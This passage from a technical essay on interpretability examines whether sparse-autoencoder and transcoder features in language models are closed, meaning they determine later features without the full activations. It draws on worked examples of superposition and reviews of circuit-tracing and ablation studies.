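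Rosas's 2025 paper leaves out the self-connections, which subtracts m/n times each neuron's own state from its input, for m patterns and n neurons. This can break closure in a small network. Suppose a network has four neurons and stores the patterns (1, 1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, 1). The states (1, −1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, 1, 1) both have an overlap of zero with every pattern. With self-connections, every input is zero, and all four neurons switch on with probability 1/16 from either state. Without them, each neuron's input is −3/4 times its own state. If β is 1, the probability that all four neurons switch on is 0.10 from the first state and 0.005 from the second. No other state has the same overlaps as the one with all neurons on, so the two starting states give different probabilities for the next overlaps.

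Rosas simulated a 20 × 20 network with three letters in eight orientations each, so m/n was only 24/400, or 0.06. But the simulation used a different learning rule, the pseudo-inverse rule, which keeps the self-connections. Under this rule, W projects the state onto the space that the patterns span, so the next step depends only on 24 readings of the state. Closure is therefore exact for these readings, and Rosas's self-prediction test covered only the further groupings based on symmetry.

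This network also shows that features can be closed without describing an activation well. In a random state of the 400 neurons, the projection onto the 24 patterns contains on average 6% of the squared length. An autoencoder that lost the other 94% would fail by the usual standard of reconstruction, but in this network the lost part has no effect on the next step. The features are closed because of how the weights were built. In a transformer, researchers fit the features after training, and nothing guarantees that the next layer's output depends only on the activation's components along those directions.

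### A protocol for testing closure

No published study appears to have run a complete closure test on a transformer's features. The protocol proposed below follows from the definitions. It combines prediction, intervention and a forecast over several layers, because each can detect problems that the others miss.

The experimenter would first estimate the observational gap on natural texts with the two predictors described above, one given the features and the other the full activations. If each predictor gives a probability that each next-layer feature is active, its average surprise on new texts, in bits, is an upper estimate of the uncertainty that its inputs leave. A low value for the feature-based predictor is evidence that the level is nearly closed on such texts, but a high value is ambiguous because a better predictor might exist.

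Swaps can settle the ambiguous cases. Take two texts, A and B, and combine the features of one with the error of the other:

$$h^*=W_{\text{dec}}z_A+b_{\text{dec}}+e_B.$$

The experimenter first checks that encoding $h^*$ still gives $z_A$ and discards the pairs that fail, because an unfamiliar error can switch features on or off. For each remaining pair, the experimenter runs the layer once on the original activation of A and once on $h^*$, which is an interchange intervention on what the features leave out. Closure requires the next features to be the same in both runs, so a single clear difference refutes any claim of exact closure that covers $h^*$. The typical difference measures the size of the failure.

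Published experiments usually do the reverse. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* subtract a feature's contribution from the residual stream and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. This shows that the feature has an effect but doesn't test whether the error also has one.

The choice of B matters because an error from an unrelated text may produce an activation that the model never reaches by itself. Using a text with similar features keeps $h^*$ closer to natural activations. If the features pass the test with similar texts but fail with unrelated ones, they resemble the bit Y from the section on interventions, which was closed in the data but not when an experimenter set its value.

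For the multi-layer *rollout*, the experimenter encodes the features once, at an early layer, and then applies the fitted maps $G_\ell$ in sequence without using the original activations again. Comparing the results with the true features at each later layer shows whether small errors accumulate or fade, as they can in Markov chains. Ameisen and colleagues do something similar when they replace all of a model's MLPs with transcoder features, and they warn that errors can compound across layers. The transcoders also receive activations unlike those in their training data, because the earlier replacements have already changed the residual stream. Their error-corrected model for a single prompt can't serve as a rollout, because it reuses the errors and attention patterns from the original run.

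All of these measurements need controls. A dictionary of random directions shows how much predictability comes from the method alone, but it must have the same number of active features as the real dictionary. With 16,000 random features and no limit on how many can be active, about 8,000 would be active at once, enough to recover all 2,304 numbers in each Gemma vector. The random dictionary would then pass every test of closure because it would discard no information.

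Matching the dimension raises a similar problem. A projection onto the 100 directions in which activations vary most has as many numbers as the sparse code has active features. But the sparse code also records which 100 of the 16,000 features are active, which can carry up to about 870 bits. A second projection with the same reconstruction error as the autoencoder would be a fairer comparison. Features found in an untrained network with random weights provide another control. If they are as nearly closed as those of the trained network, training didn't produce the closure.

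The closest published work uses part of the layerwise condition as a training goal. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) train features in eight language models, working backwards from the output. They train the last layer's features to reproduce the model's output probabilities. They then train each earlier layer's features so that decoding them and passing the result through the next layer's encoder matches the next layer's actual features. The link to the output prevents the trivial solution in which no feature is ever active. They report a closer correspondence between adjacent layers than other sparse-feature methods achieve, but caution that this measure overlaps with their training objective.

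Their training error is an unreliable estimate of the closure gap because the formula predicts each token position from the features at that position alone, while the real layer also uses attention to bring in information from earlier positions. A large error could mean that the features leave something out, or only that the formula lacked features from other positions. The full protocol would distinguish these explanations. It wouldn't require new dictionaries, since residual-stream autoencoders already exist for every layer of the GPT, Gemma and Llama models used in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*.

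## When does interference between superposed features break closure?

A network can store more features than its activations have dimensions, but only if some of the features have overlapping directions. Researchers call this *superposition*. It causes *interference*, which means that a component that reads one feature also picks up part of any active feature that overlaps with it. Interference is therefore an obvious possible cause when a description in terms of features is not closed.

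### More features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in small networks that they trained to compress a list of features x into a shorter vector h and then recover it:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}h+b).$$

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two dimensions, how the network stored the features depended on how often they were active. When the features were nearly always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, networks never stored more features than they had dimensions.

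Most of these features were independent of each other. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of network to record which of 10,000 common words appear in passages of Wikipedia. Words that tend to occur together often got overlapping directions, and the resulting interference was useful. For example, "December" contributes to the reading of "Christmas". *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, which arises because two concepts are related.

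### Three features in a plane

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with three features to show what a superposed code can and can't recover. Each feature is either on or off, and the three are stored as unit vectors at 120° to each other in a plane, so the dot product of any two is −1/2. The activation is the sum of the active features' vectors, and the next layer reads each feature as the ReLU of its dot product with the activation.

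| Active features | Dot products | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, its reading is exact. When two are active, each halves the other's reading, and when three are active, they cancel out. Whether this interference breaks closure depends on which features the description includes.

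### Tracking every feature

If the description includes all three features, with values $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, the next reading of feature 1 is

$$r_1=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(f_1-\tfrac12f_2-\tfrac12f_3\big),$$

and the other two readings have the same form. The present features determine the next ones, so the gap is zero. The interference is as strong as ever, but the law takes it into account. If the next layer writes the readings (0.5, 0.5, 0) along the same vectors and reads them again, the result is (0.25, 0.25, 0). The pair fades by half at every layer, and the features predict this exactly.

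Interference makes the law less simple here. If each feature had its own dimension, the law would be $r_1=f_1$, and the laws for the three readings would have three terms in total instead of nine. With 16,000 features, interference could raise the number of terms from 16,000 to 256 million.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections *interference weights*. They are really present in the network but either do nothing for its performance or make it worse. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note they describe as very preliminary, the researchers trained two copies of a toy network from different random starting points. The useful weights agreed between the copies, but the interference weights were unrelated.

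In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the transformer as about 331 million weights connecting tokens, positions, 4,096 transcoder features and outputs. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. A description that includes this weight predicts the network's behaviour correctly, so the weight doesn't threaten closure, but it does mislead anyone who reads the weights to find out what the network has learned.

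Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output raised the model's prediction error by only about 0.01 nats (0.014 bits). But in a random sample, tens of percent of the weights measurably improved the predictions, so removing all the interference would still leave tens of millions of weights. Turner and colleagues suspect that a sparser description would require different features.

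Dropping interference terms also makes the predictions less accurate. In the three-vector example, it leaves $r_1=f_1$, which predicts a reading of 1 whenever feature 1 is active, but the true reading is 0.5 if one other feature is also active.

### Leaving a feature out

Now suppose that the dictionary lacks feature 3, which is active 10% of the time, independently of the other two. In state (1, 0), with feature 1 active and feature 2 inactive, the next reading of feature 1 has a 90% chance of being 1 and a 10% chance of being 0.5. This leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, all of which the full activation would remove, so the description is not closed.

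A missing feature does no harm if the tracked features reveal whether it is active. If feature 3 were active exactly when feature 1 is, feature 1 would always read 0.5 in state (1, 0), and there would be no uncertainty. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) tested for a related kind of predictability in the language model OpenLLaMA-3B. A second model, trained to predict a sparse autoencoder's error from the autoencoder's own features, reduced that error by about 23%. The part of the error that the features can predict does not threaten closure. However, linear terms made up 95.5% of the correction. An autoencoder's decoder is already linear, so much of the gain may only mean that the decoder fitted those features poorly.

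### Features that the activation doesn't determine

In the plane, the activation is zero both when no feature is active and when all three are. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can tell these two cases apart. If the macro state is meant to be the set of active features, a single micro state has two macro values. This description therefore isn't a coarse-graining of the activation, and we can't yet ask whether it is closed.

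Collisions are more common if features can have any positive strength, because adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the activation unchanged. The activation determines the strengths only if at most two features are ever active together.

The features of a sparse autoencoder can't fail this way, because the encoder computes them from the activation. Its output is the same for both patterns, so it must be wrong for one of them. The failure arises when researchers define a feature by a property of the input, such as "the text is in French", and assume that the activation contains it. They can avoid it by limiting the claim to inputs without collisions, or by taking the text itself as the micro state. The text determines all three features, and the law for $r_1$ is then closed even for the colliding patterns, since both lead to readings of zero.

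### Is interference a failure of closure?

Interference between features that the description tracks doesn't generally break closure, because it leaves the gap at zero. Closure can also fail without any interference. In the previous section's example with two activation entries u and v, the directions are at right angles, but the feature that reads u isn't closed because the layer adds part of v to it. Interference is only one way that something a description omits can make its next features unpredictable.

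A larger dictionary may close a gap in the description by including the missing features, but each added feature can interfere with all the others, which makes the law longer.

### What a threshold can remove

The ReLU already blocks some of the interference from a missing feature. When features 1 and 2 are both inactive, an active feature 3 gives each of them a dot product of −0.5, which the ReLU turns into zero.

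Positive overlap also requires a negative bias, b in Elhage and colleagues' formula. In a pentagon of unit vectors, an active feature gives each of its two neighbours a reading of 0.31. If we increase the vectors' squared length to 1.45 and set the bias to −0.45, a single active feature reads exactly 1 and the other four read 0. An inactive feature then reads 0 whether or not a missing neighbour is active. Training produced adjustments of this kind in the networks.

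An active feature has no such protection. Its reading rises from 1 to 1.45 if a missing neighbour is also active, and falls to 0 if a missing feature from the far side of the pentagon is active. Negative overlap is therefore harmful too when both features are active, although *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats positive overlap as the harmful kind because it can produce readings of features that aren't there.

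To protect active features, a layer has to level out high readings as well as low ones. Two ReLUs are enough:

$$s(x)=4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac14)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12).$$

This function is 0 up to 1/4 and 1 from 1/2 upwards. If the next layer applies it to the dot products in the three-vector example, the output for feature 1 is 1 in state (1, 0) whether or not feature 3 is active. Features 1 and 2 are then exactly closed without feature 3, as long as they never occur together. If they can occur together, an active feature 3 still cancels both, and no function of the dot products can restore them. Shi and colleagues describe theoretical networks that alternate computation with correction layers so that interference doesn't build up with depth, but training isn't guaranteed to find such weights.

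A cutoff works only if the interference is small compared with the difference between an inactive and an active feature, which is harder when many features are active. For example, using the dimensions of the Gemma autoencoders in the previous section, suppose that 100 of 16,000 features are active with strength 1, and that features have random directions in 2,304 dimensions. Two directions typically overlap by only about 0.02, but the combined interference from 100 features has a standard deviation of about 0.21. A cutoff of 0.5 would miss about one active feature and let through about 130 inactive ones. Raising it to 0.8 would let through only about one inactive feature but miss about 17 active ones. Trained directions aren't random, so a real network may do better.

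Shi and colleagues report that a fixed linear readout that works for every combination of k active features needs a number of dimensions that grows almost as fast as k². An analyst who searches for the sparsest explanation of an activation can recover the features from a number of dimensions that grows only in proportion to k, apart from a logarithmic factor. But knowing which features are present doesn't remove their interference, because the next layer still responds to their dot products. A sparse autoencoder's threshold doesn't remove interference either, because the next layer still receives the weak features that the threshold deletes from the description.

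### Sparsity and the average gap

Suppose again that feature 3 is missing, that each feature is active with probability p, and that features 1 and 2 never occur together. With the plain ReLU, feature 3 makes a difference only when feature 1 or 2 is active. The average gap is therefore 2p times the entropy of feature 3:

| How often each feature is active | Uncertainty in state (1, 0) (bits) | Average gap (bits) | Share of predictive information missed |
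|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.469 | 0.094 | 9% |
| 1% | 0.081 | 0.0016 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.00002 | 0.1% |

Each time the features become ten times rarer, the average gap shrinks by a factor of 60 to 70. Without the ReLU, feature 3 would change the readings in every state, and the average gap would be as large as the uncertainty in the second column. Shi and colleagues find a similar contrast for two independent features stored in opposite directions along a line. With a ReLU, the unexplained share of each feature's variance approaches zero as the features become rarer, whereas the best linear readout always leaves half of the variance unexplained.

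### Why rare co-activations matter

The average gap shrinks because features 1 and 3 are active together less often, but when they are, feature 1 still reads 0.5 instead of 1. If a later neuron responds only to readings above 0.75, it stays off in those cases, however small the average is.

*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) measures the *effective interference* between two features as the product of three factors: their overlap, how often they are active together, and the average product of their strengths when they are. At 10% activity, features 1 and 3 are active together 1% of the time, so their score is −0.5 × 0.01 × 1 = −0.005. Two features with an overlap of only −0.05 that are active together 10% of the time have the same score, although they only ever interfere slightly. The paper therefore also records the three factors separately.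 The measure covers only the features in a dictionary, so it can't show the effect of a feature the dictionary lacks.

The figures in the table also assume that feature 3 is independent of the others. Suppose each feature is active 0.1% of the time, but feature 3 is active half the time that feature 1 is. State (1, 0) then leaves 1 bit of uncertainty instead of 0.011, and contributes almost 90 times as much to the average gap. Training can reduce this problem. The networks of Elhage and colleagues tended to use perpendicular directions for features that occur together, and opposite directions for features that never do. But features that rarely occur together in the training data may often do so in some specialised set of texts.

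An attacker can also deliberately combine features that rarely occur together in ordinary text. Elhage and colleagues altered the inputs of their toy networks by up to a tenth of the average input's size, choosing the changes that did the most damage. The networks' vulnerability to these changes more than tripled as superposition formed. A closure test meant to cover attacks therefore has to include deliberately chosen inputs and report the errors on them separately from the average error.

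## How nearly closed are the sparse features found in trained language models?

No published study appears to have measured the closure gap of a feature dictionary in a trained language model. Two studies made similar measurements. In one, Kaneko and colleagues measured how much the output probabilities shifted on 10,000 tokens of web text when one layer's activations passed through their sparse features. This is the output measure from the section on layers, and it doesn't test closure itself.

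*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compresses a transformer's hidden states into a limited set of discrete codes, then uses the codes to estimate how much information different parts of the computation share. The researchers tested the method on two variables that share a known amount of information. Each variable has 1,024 values, and the second copies the first with a chosen probability and otherwise takes one of the other values at random. If the probability is 1/2, the two share 4.0 bits. The researchers represented each value by hidden states from a trained model and compared the information shared by the resulting codes with the known amount.

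One could estimate a closure gap similarly, as the information the full activation carries about the next features minus the information the present features carry about them. But coding can only lose information, so both estimates would tend to be too low, and their difference could be too high or too low. The other results come from experiments with different aims, and each addresses only part of the definition of closure.

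### Replacing every MLP with features

Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer research model with a cross-layer transcoder that has 10 million features. Attention ran as usual on the resulting activations. The most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts. The researchers tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. This excludes easy tokens, where the predictions would probably match more often, and the original model's mistakes, where they might match less often.

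The experiment tests closure over many layers but measures only the final output. The transcoder's reconstruction errors are left out at every layer, and one bad error can change the token, so failures at individual layers could still be rare. If each of the model's 17 MLPs had an independent 4% chance of making the token wrong, the token would still be right half the time. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7% with 235 features active. Larger transcoders reproduced the original token more often, so the 50% figure applies to one transcoder and is not the best that features could do.

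*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, reports a similar result for GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features, of which 79 are active at a time. The transcoder reached a token accuracy of 59%.

Goodfire then examined how the features handle prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. Earlier research had found neurons in GPT-2 Small that promote years after the given one and suppress years before it. Some of the transcoder's most influential features instead promoted large numbers whatever the starting year. One of them promotes 62 even when the starting year is 90. Another feature contributed only for starting years between 6 and 14. This suggests that a transcoder can divide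 the computation differently from the network it imitates, in which case changing one of its features may not have the expected effect. It isn't evidence against closure, because many such features together could still compare the years correctly.

### How much of an answer starts in the errors

Ameisen and colleagues use the error-corrected model described earlier, with its fixed attention patterns and normalisation factors, to draw an *attribution graph* for a single prompt. The graph shows how much each active feature, input token and error contributes to later features and to the output. Errors appear as *error nodes*, which have outgoing connections but no incoming ones.

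To trace an answer to its sources, the researchers take the absolute value of each contribution to a node and scale these values to add up to 1. They then follow the contributions back from the output. Every path ends at an input token or an error node, and the share that ends at input tokens is the *replacement score*. The *completeness score* uses only each node's direct inputs. It is the share of those inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over nodes with more weight on those that influence the output most.

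For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the replacement score is 0.61. So 39% of the influence on the answer starts in the errors. The completeness score for the same prompt is 0.80.

With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness is almost as high, at 0.78, but the replacement score is only 0.37, probably because the paths are longer. On another prompt, paths averaged 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder. If errors supplied 22% of the influence at every step, 40% would remain free of error after 3.7 steps. At 20% per step, 60% would remain after 2.3 steps. These figures are close to the two replacement scores.

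Simplifying a graph leaves even more unexplained. On a prompt that asks for an acronym, keeping 236 nodes gives a completeness of 0.87 and keeping 55 gives 0.70, when the discarded nodes are counted as errors.

The scores are evidence about whether features at earlier layers determine later ones, but they don't measure the closure gap. They can overstate the gap, because two errors that cancel each other both count as influence, and because an error that the features can predict doesn't break closure. They can also understate it, because fixing the attention patterns hides any effect the errors have on those patterns.

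Sometimes most of the computation is in choosing which earlier words to attend to. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model copied the letter B, but not how it recognised 1945 as the right year. The features are closed only if they also determine the attention patterns.

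On unusual text, the errors can dominate. When Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capital letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The model refused the request, but the graph couldn't show what in the request led to the refusal.

### Predicting the effects of a change

Ameisen and colleagues also tested how well the corrected replacement model predicts the effects of interventions. They changed the activations at one token position in both this model and the original, kept the attention patterns fixed, and compared the resulting changes in later activations. One layer after the intervention, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. For other starting layers and other kinds of change, the similarity was between 0.6 and 0.8.

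The normalised squared error was about 0.4. A vector at a cosine of 0.8 to the true change leaves an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, whatever its length. So one layer after the intervention, the replacement model gets the size of the change about right, and most of the error is in the direction.

The predictions become much worse over several layers. The direction drifts gradually, but the size can be wrong by a large factor, and the size errors are greater with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect that these size errors arise because the replacement model fixes the normalisation factors, which adjust in the original model when an activation grows. The replacement model also holds its error terms constant, although changing the activations could alter them. The result is evidence about the particular law the replacement model uses, and a law with adjustable normalisation might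 predict the same features better.

In a test on 20 prompts, the researchers removed each feature in turn and compared its effect on later features with its influence in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72. Direct effects between features follow almost automatically from the weights once attention is fixed, so the test is informative mainly about indirect effects, and a rank correlation checks only their order, not their size.

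The researchers often had to set a feature to a negative multiple of its value to change the model's answer, because setting it to zero had too little effect. They take this as a sign that their interventions capture only part of the mechanism.

### Testing circuits without their errors

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, treated errors as parts of the network that could be kept or removed. They used autoencoders for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The task was to choose the right verb form in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". They estimated how much each feature and error affected the choice, and kept those whose effect exceeded a threshold as the circuit.

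To test a circuit C, they set everything outside it to its average value, a procedure called *mean ablation*, and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right verb. Let m be this preference, M the full model and ∅ the model with everything set to its average. The score is

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Circuits of about 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma scored above one half, but these nodes included error terms. Removing the residual stream errors lowered the score severely, and larger circuits couldn't fully restore it. Removing only the attention and MLP errors did less damage. This makes sense because an MLP error affects what one layer adds, while a residual stream error affects everything that earlier layers have written. The scores leave out the first third of each circuit, so the tests don't cover the earliest layers.

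Removing a few of the features eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb, even with every error left in place. The features were therefore necessary for this task but not sufficient. The evidence against sufficiency applies only to these particular dictionaries, and only as judged by the model's output.

Research from 2024 had already shown that autoencoder errors are not like random noise. Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than a random change of the same size did. Joshua Engels and co-authors found that a linear function of the activation could predict a large part of the error, which was surprising even though every error is some function of the activation. But closure depends on whether the *features* can predict the error's effects, and the activation contains more information than the features do.

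### What mean ablation can't detect

Mean ablation can also make a circuit look more self-contained than it is. Suppose a feature's next value is u + v, where u is its present value and v is an input from outside the circuit that is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Mean ablation sets v to its average, zero, so the next value is exactly u and the circuit appears self-contained. In normal operation, predicting that the next value will be u is wrong by 1 every time.

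Mean ablation therefore tests whether a circuit can do a task without information from outside. Closure also requires that ordinary variation outside the circuit doesn't change the values inside it. Copying v from another text, as in the swap test proposed in the section on layers, would reveal such changes.

### Circuits made of neurons

Small circuits can sometimes be found without a dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues looked for circuits among the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, using the same verb task (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them almost eliminated the model's preference for the right verb. For each type of sentence, they found the circuit with 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 others.

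Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to reach a faithfulness of only one half. Arora and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the earlier study measuring neurons at the output of the MLP, after a matrix has mixed them together. Measuring them before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's effect then closed the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoder features.

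Neurons have no reconstruction error, since the values of all an MLP's neurons determine its output exactly. But the full set of neurons is part of the micro state, so its lack of error is not evidence about a macro level. The circuit of 200 neurons omits detail and still works on this task. However, the test used mean ablation, left attention running, and covered only four kinds of sentence. It shows that this behaviour has a compact description without a learned dictionary, but it doesn't show that the 200 neurons are closed.

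### Training a network to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) changed the network instead of the dictionary, training transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron connects to few others.

For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with every other node fixed at its average over the training data. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15. If the loss is measured in nats, this means giving the right completion a probability of about 86%. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predict code equally well. Removing the circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance.

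One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the whole network, including the 9 in the circuit. The other 32 are possible routes for outside influence, and mean ablation holds the values at their other ends constant.

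A second circuit provides stronger evidence, because its own law predicts how the complete model behaves on inputs outside the examples used to find it. The model decides whether to close one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes. The complete model made the predicted mistakes with nothing ablated, and so did ordinary transformers of similar ability.

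These results come from small models. Gao and colleagues could not scale the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and sparse models like these are very inefficient to train and run. They also report preliminary results with *bridges*, which translate between the activations of an ordinary transformer and those of a sparse one trained alongside it. One training goal is for the bridges to predict the sparse model's activations from the ordinary model's at every layer. Another is for mixed runs, which use some layers from each model, to reproduce the ordinary model's output. Together, these goals come close to the condition for closure across a layer, with the sparse model supplying the macro law.

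### Do wider dictionaries find more features that matter?

If a dictionary fails to be closed because it lacks features, making it wider should help. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, compared seven autoencoders for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, ranging from 16,384 to 1,048,576 features. On 200 prompts, they estimated each feature's average effect on the output by multiplying its activity by the output's sensitivity to it. They set a threshold that 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary exceeded, and used it for the others too.

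| | Smallest dictionary | Largest dictionary | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 16,384 | 1,048,576 | 64 times |
| Features that fire regularly | 15,973 | 249,566 | 15.6 times |
| Features above the effect threshold | 328 | 1,427 | 4.35 times |

Sarkar and Deka conclude that the number of causally effective features levels off at an estimated 1,990, with a wide 95% interval of 545 to 5,130. They also report that a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, has 328 effective features at the same dictionary size. That count follows from their threshold, which they recalculated so that 2% of the 16,384 features would exceed it.

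The extra features may still be useful despite the slow growth. Suppose a feature for cities splits into ten features for particular cities, each active a tenth as often. The average effect of each is then a tenth of the original's, so all ten may fall below the threshold although their total effect is the same. The count also relies on estimated effects, which correlated at 0.84 with the effects of copying in values from other prompts, but only at 0.36 with the effects of setting features to zero. Finally, the count omits the error's effect on the next layer. That effect would have to fall as the dictionary grows if wider dictionaries are more nearly closed.

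### Removing features for single words

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to just one word and its variants, so they knew in advance which output each feature should affect. They subtracted each feature's contribution wherever it was active and measured the change in the model's score for the feature's word. They then compared this change with the effect of removing other features of similar strength.

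Across seven combinations of model and autoencoder, removing features lowered the word's score significantly in 178 of 208 layers. The effects were often small. In Gemma-2-2B, with one family of autoencoders, the average drop was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers, which reduces the odds of the word by about 2%, and 0.26 in the last quarter, which reduces them by about 23%. Removing features from early layers had less effect on the output but disturbed later layers more.

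The researchers also checked whether they could still read the word from the same layer after removing the feature. They counted the word as recovered if its rank among all possible tokens at most doubled after the removal. This happened for 62% to 71% of features in the Gemma-2 models and for 96% to 98% in two models based on Llama. The Llama models also used a different family of autoencoders, so we can't tell whether the models or the autoencoders caused the difference.

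Recovery means that something else in the activation carries the same information. If other features carry it, the description loses no information. If the error carries a copy, closure could hold on natural text but fail when an experimenter changes the feature, as it did for the bit Y, whose twin W determined what happened next. Cho and colleagues changed only the features, so telling these cases apart would require the swap test.

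### Three explanations for a large error

A large error can arise because the dictionary lacks some features, the encoder assigns wrong values to features in the dictionary, or the activation has a structure that no sparse dictionary fits. The three vectors from the previous section, which lie in a plane at 120° to each other, illustrate the first two cases.

Suppose the dictionary contains only features 1 and 2, and the activation is the vector for feature 3. No positive combination of those two is closer to the activation than zero is, so the error is the whole activation. Adding feature 3 to the dictionary removes the error.

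Now suppose the dictionary contains all three features, and features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1. An encoder that estimates each feature's strength by its dot product gets 0.5 for both. The reconstruction is then half as long as it should be, which leaves 25% of the squared length as error. The code (1, 1, 0) would have no error, so the error comes from the encoder.

A point that can lie anywhere on a circle is an example of an activation that doesn't fit a sparse dictionary. If only one feature can be active at a time, a dictionary with 6 evenly spaced directions leaves an average squared error of 8.7%. The error is 2.3% with 12 directions and 0.6% with 24. Each doubling cuts the error to about a quarter, but no finite dictionary removes it, although two ordinary coordinates describe the point exactly. A falling error in wider dictionaries therefore doesn't prove that the smaller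 ones had merely missed some features.

| Experiment | If features are missing | If the encoder is wrong | If no sparse dictionary fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the dictionary, and search for the best code with the same number of active features | Error remains | Error mostly disappears | Error remains |
| Add features | Error disappears on the texts where the new features are active | Error remains on the texts that the encoder misreads | Error shrinks gradually on most texts |
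| Describe the error with a few ordinary coordinates | Fails if many different features are missing | Fails if many different features are misread | Works if the structure has few dimensions |

Real errors may mix all three causes, and some structure may be neither sparse nor low-dimensional. It would help to run the same experiments on artificial activations built from a known sparse dictionary of similar size. If an autoencoder's error is as large on these as on real activations, the size of the error is not evidence that real activations lack sparse structure.

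Existing results only hint at which explanation applies. The scrambled request suggests missing features, because it is unlike most of the text used to train the transcoder. Sarkar and Deka found that replacing a trained encoder with a random projection raised the number of effective features by a factor of 9.27, which shows that the trained encoder suppresses many features. But they did not compare the encoder's codes with the best possible ones, so the result doesn't show whether it suppresses the right features. Arora and colleagues found circuits which show that some behaviours of ordinary models have compact descriptions, but not whether whole activations do.

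After any repair that reduces the error, the experimenter has to repeat the swap test, because the size of the error alone doesn't determine whether the features are closed.

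## Do trained transformers contain closed state machines?

A transformer that predicts text one token at a time must retain some information about earlier tokens. If it retains a compact state that changes by a fixed rule with each new token, the network contains a state machine, and we can ask whether that machine is closed. Each token is then one time step, and the macro variable is a predictive state instead of a set of sparse features.

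Researchers study this question with data from *hidden Markov models*, which are Markov chains that emit a visible token at each step while their states stay hidden. Because the researchers know the chain, they can calculate the information an ideal predictor would have at each point in the sequence.

### Belief states

A predictor that can't see the hidden state can still assign each possible state a probability. This list of probabilities, η, is its *belief state*. Let $T^{(x)}$ be the matrix of probabilities for emitting token x while moving from one hidden state to another. When x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

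$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}.$$

Here $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the probability of x.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use the example of a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is 0 or 1 at random. Its three hidden states are the three positions in the pattern. An observer who starts at an unknown position has these beliefs:

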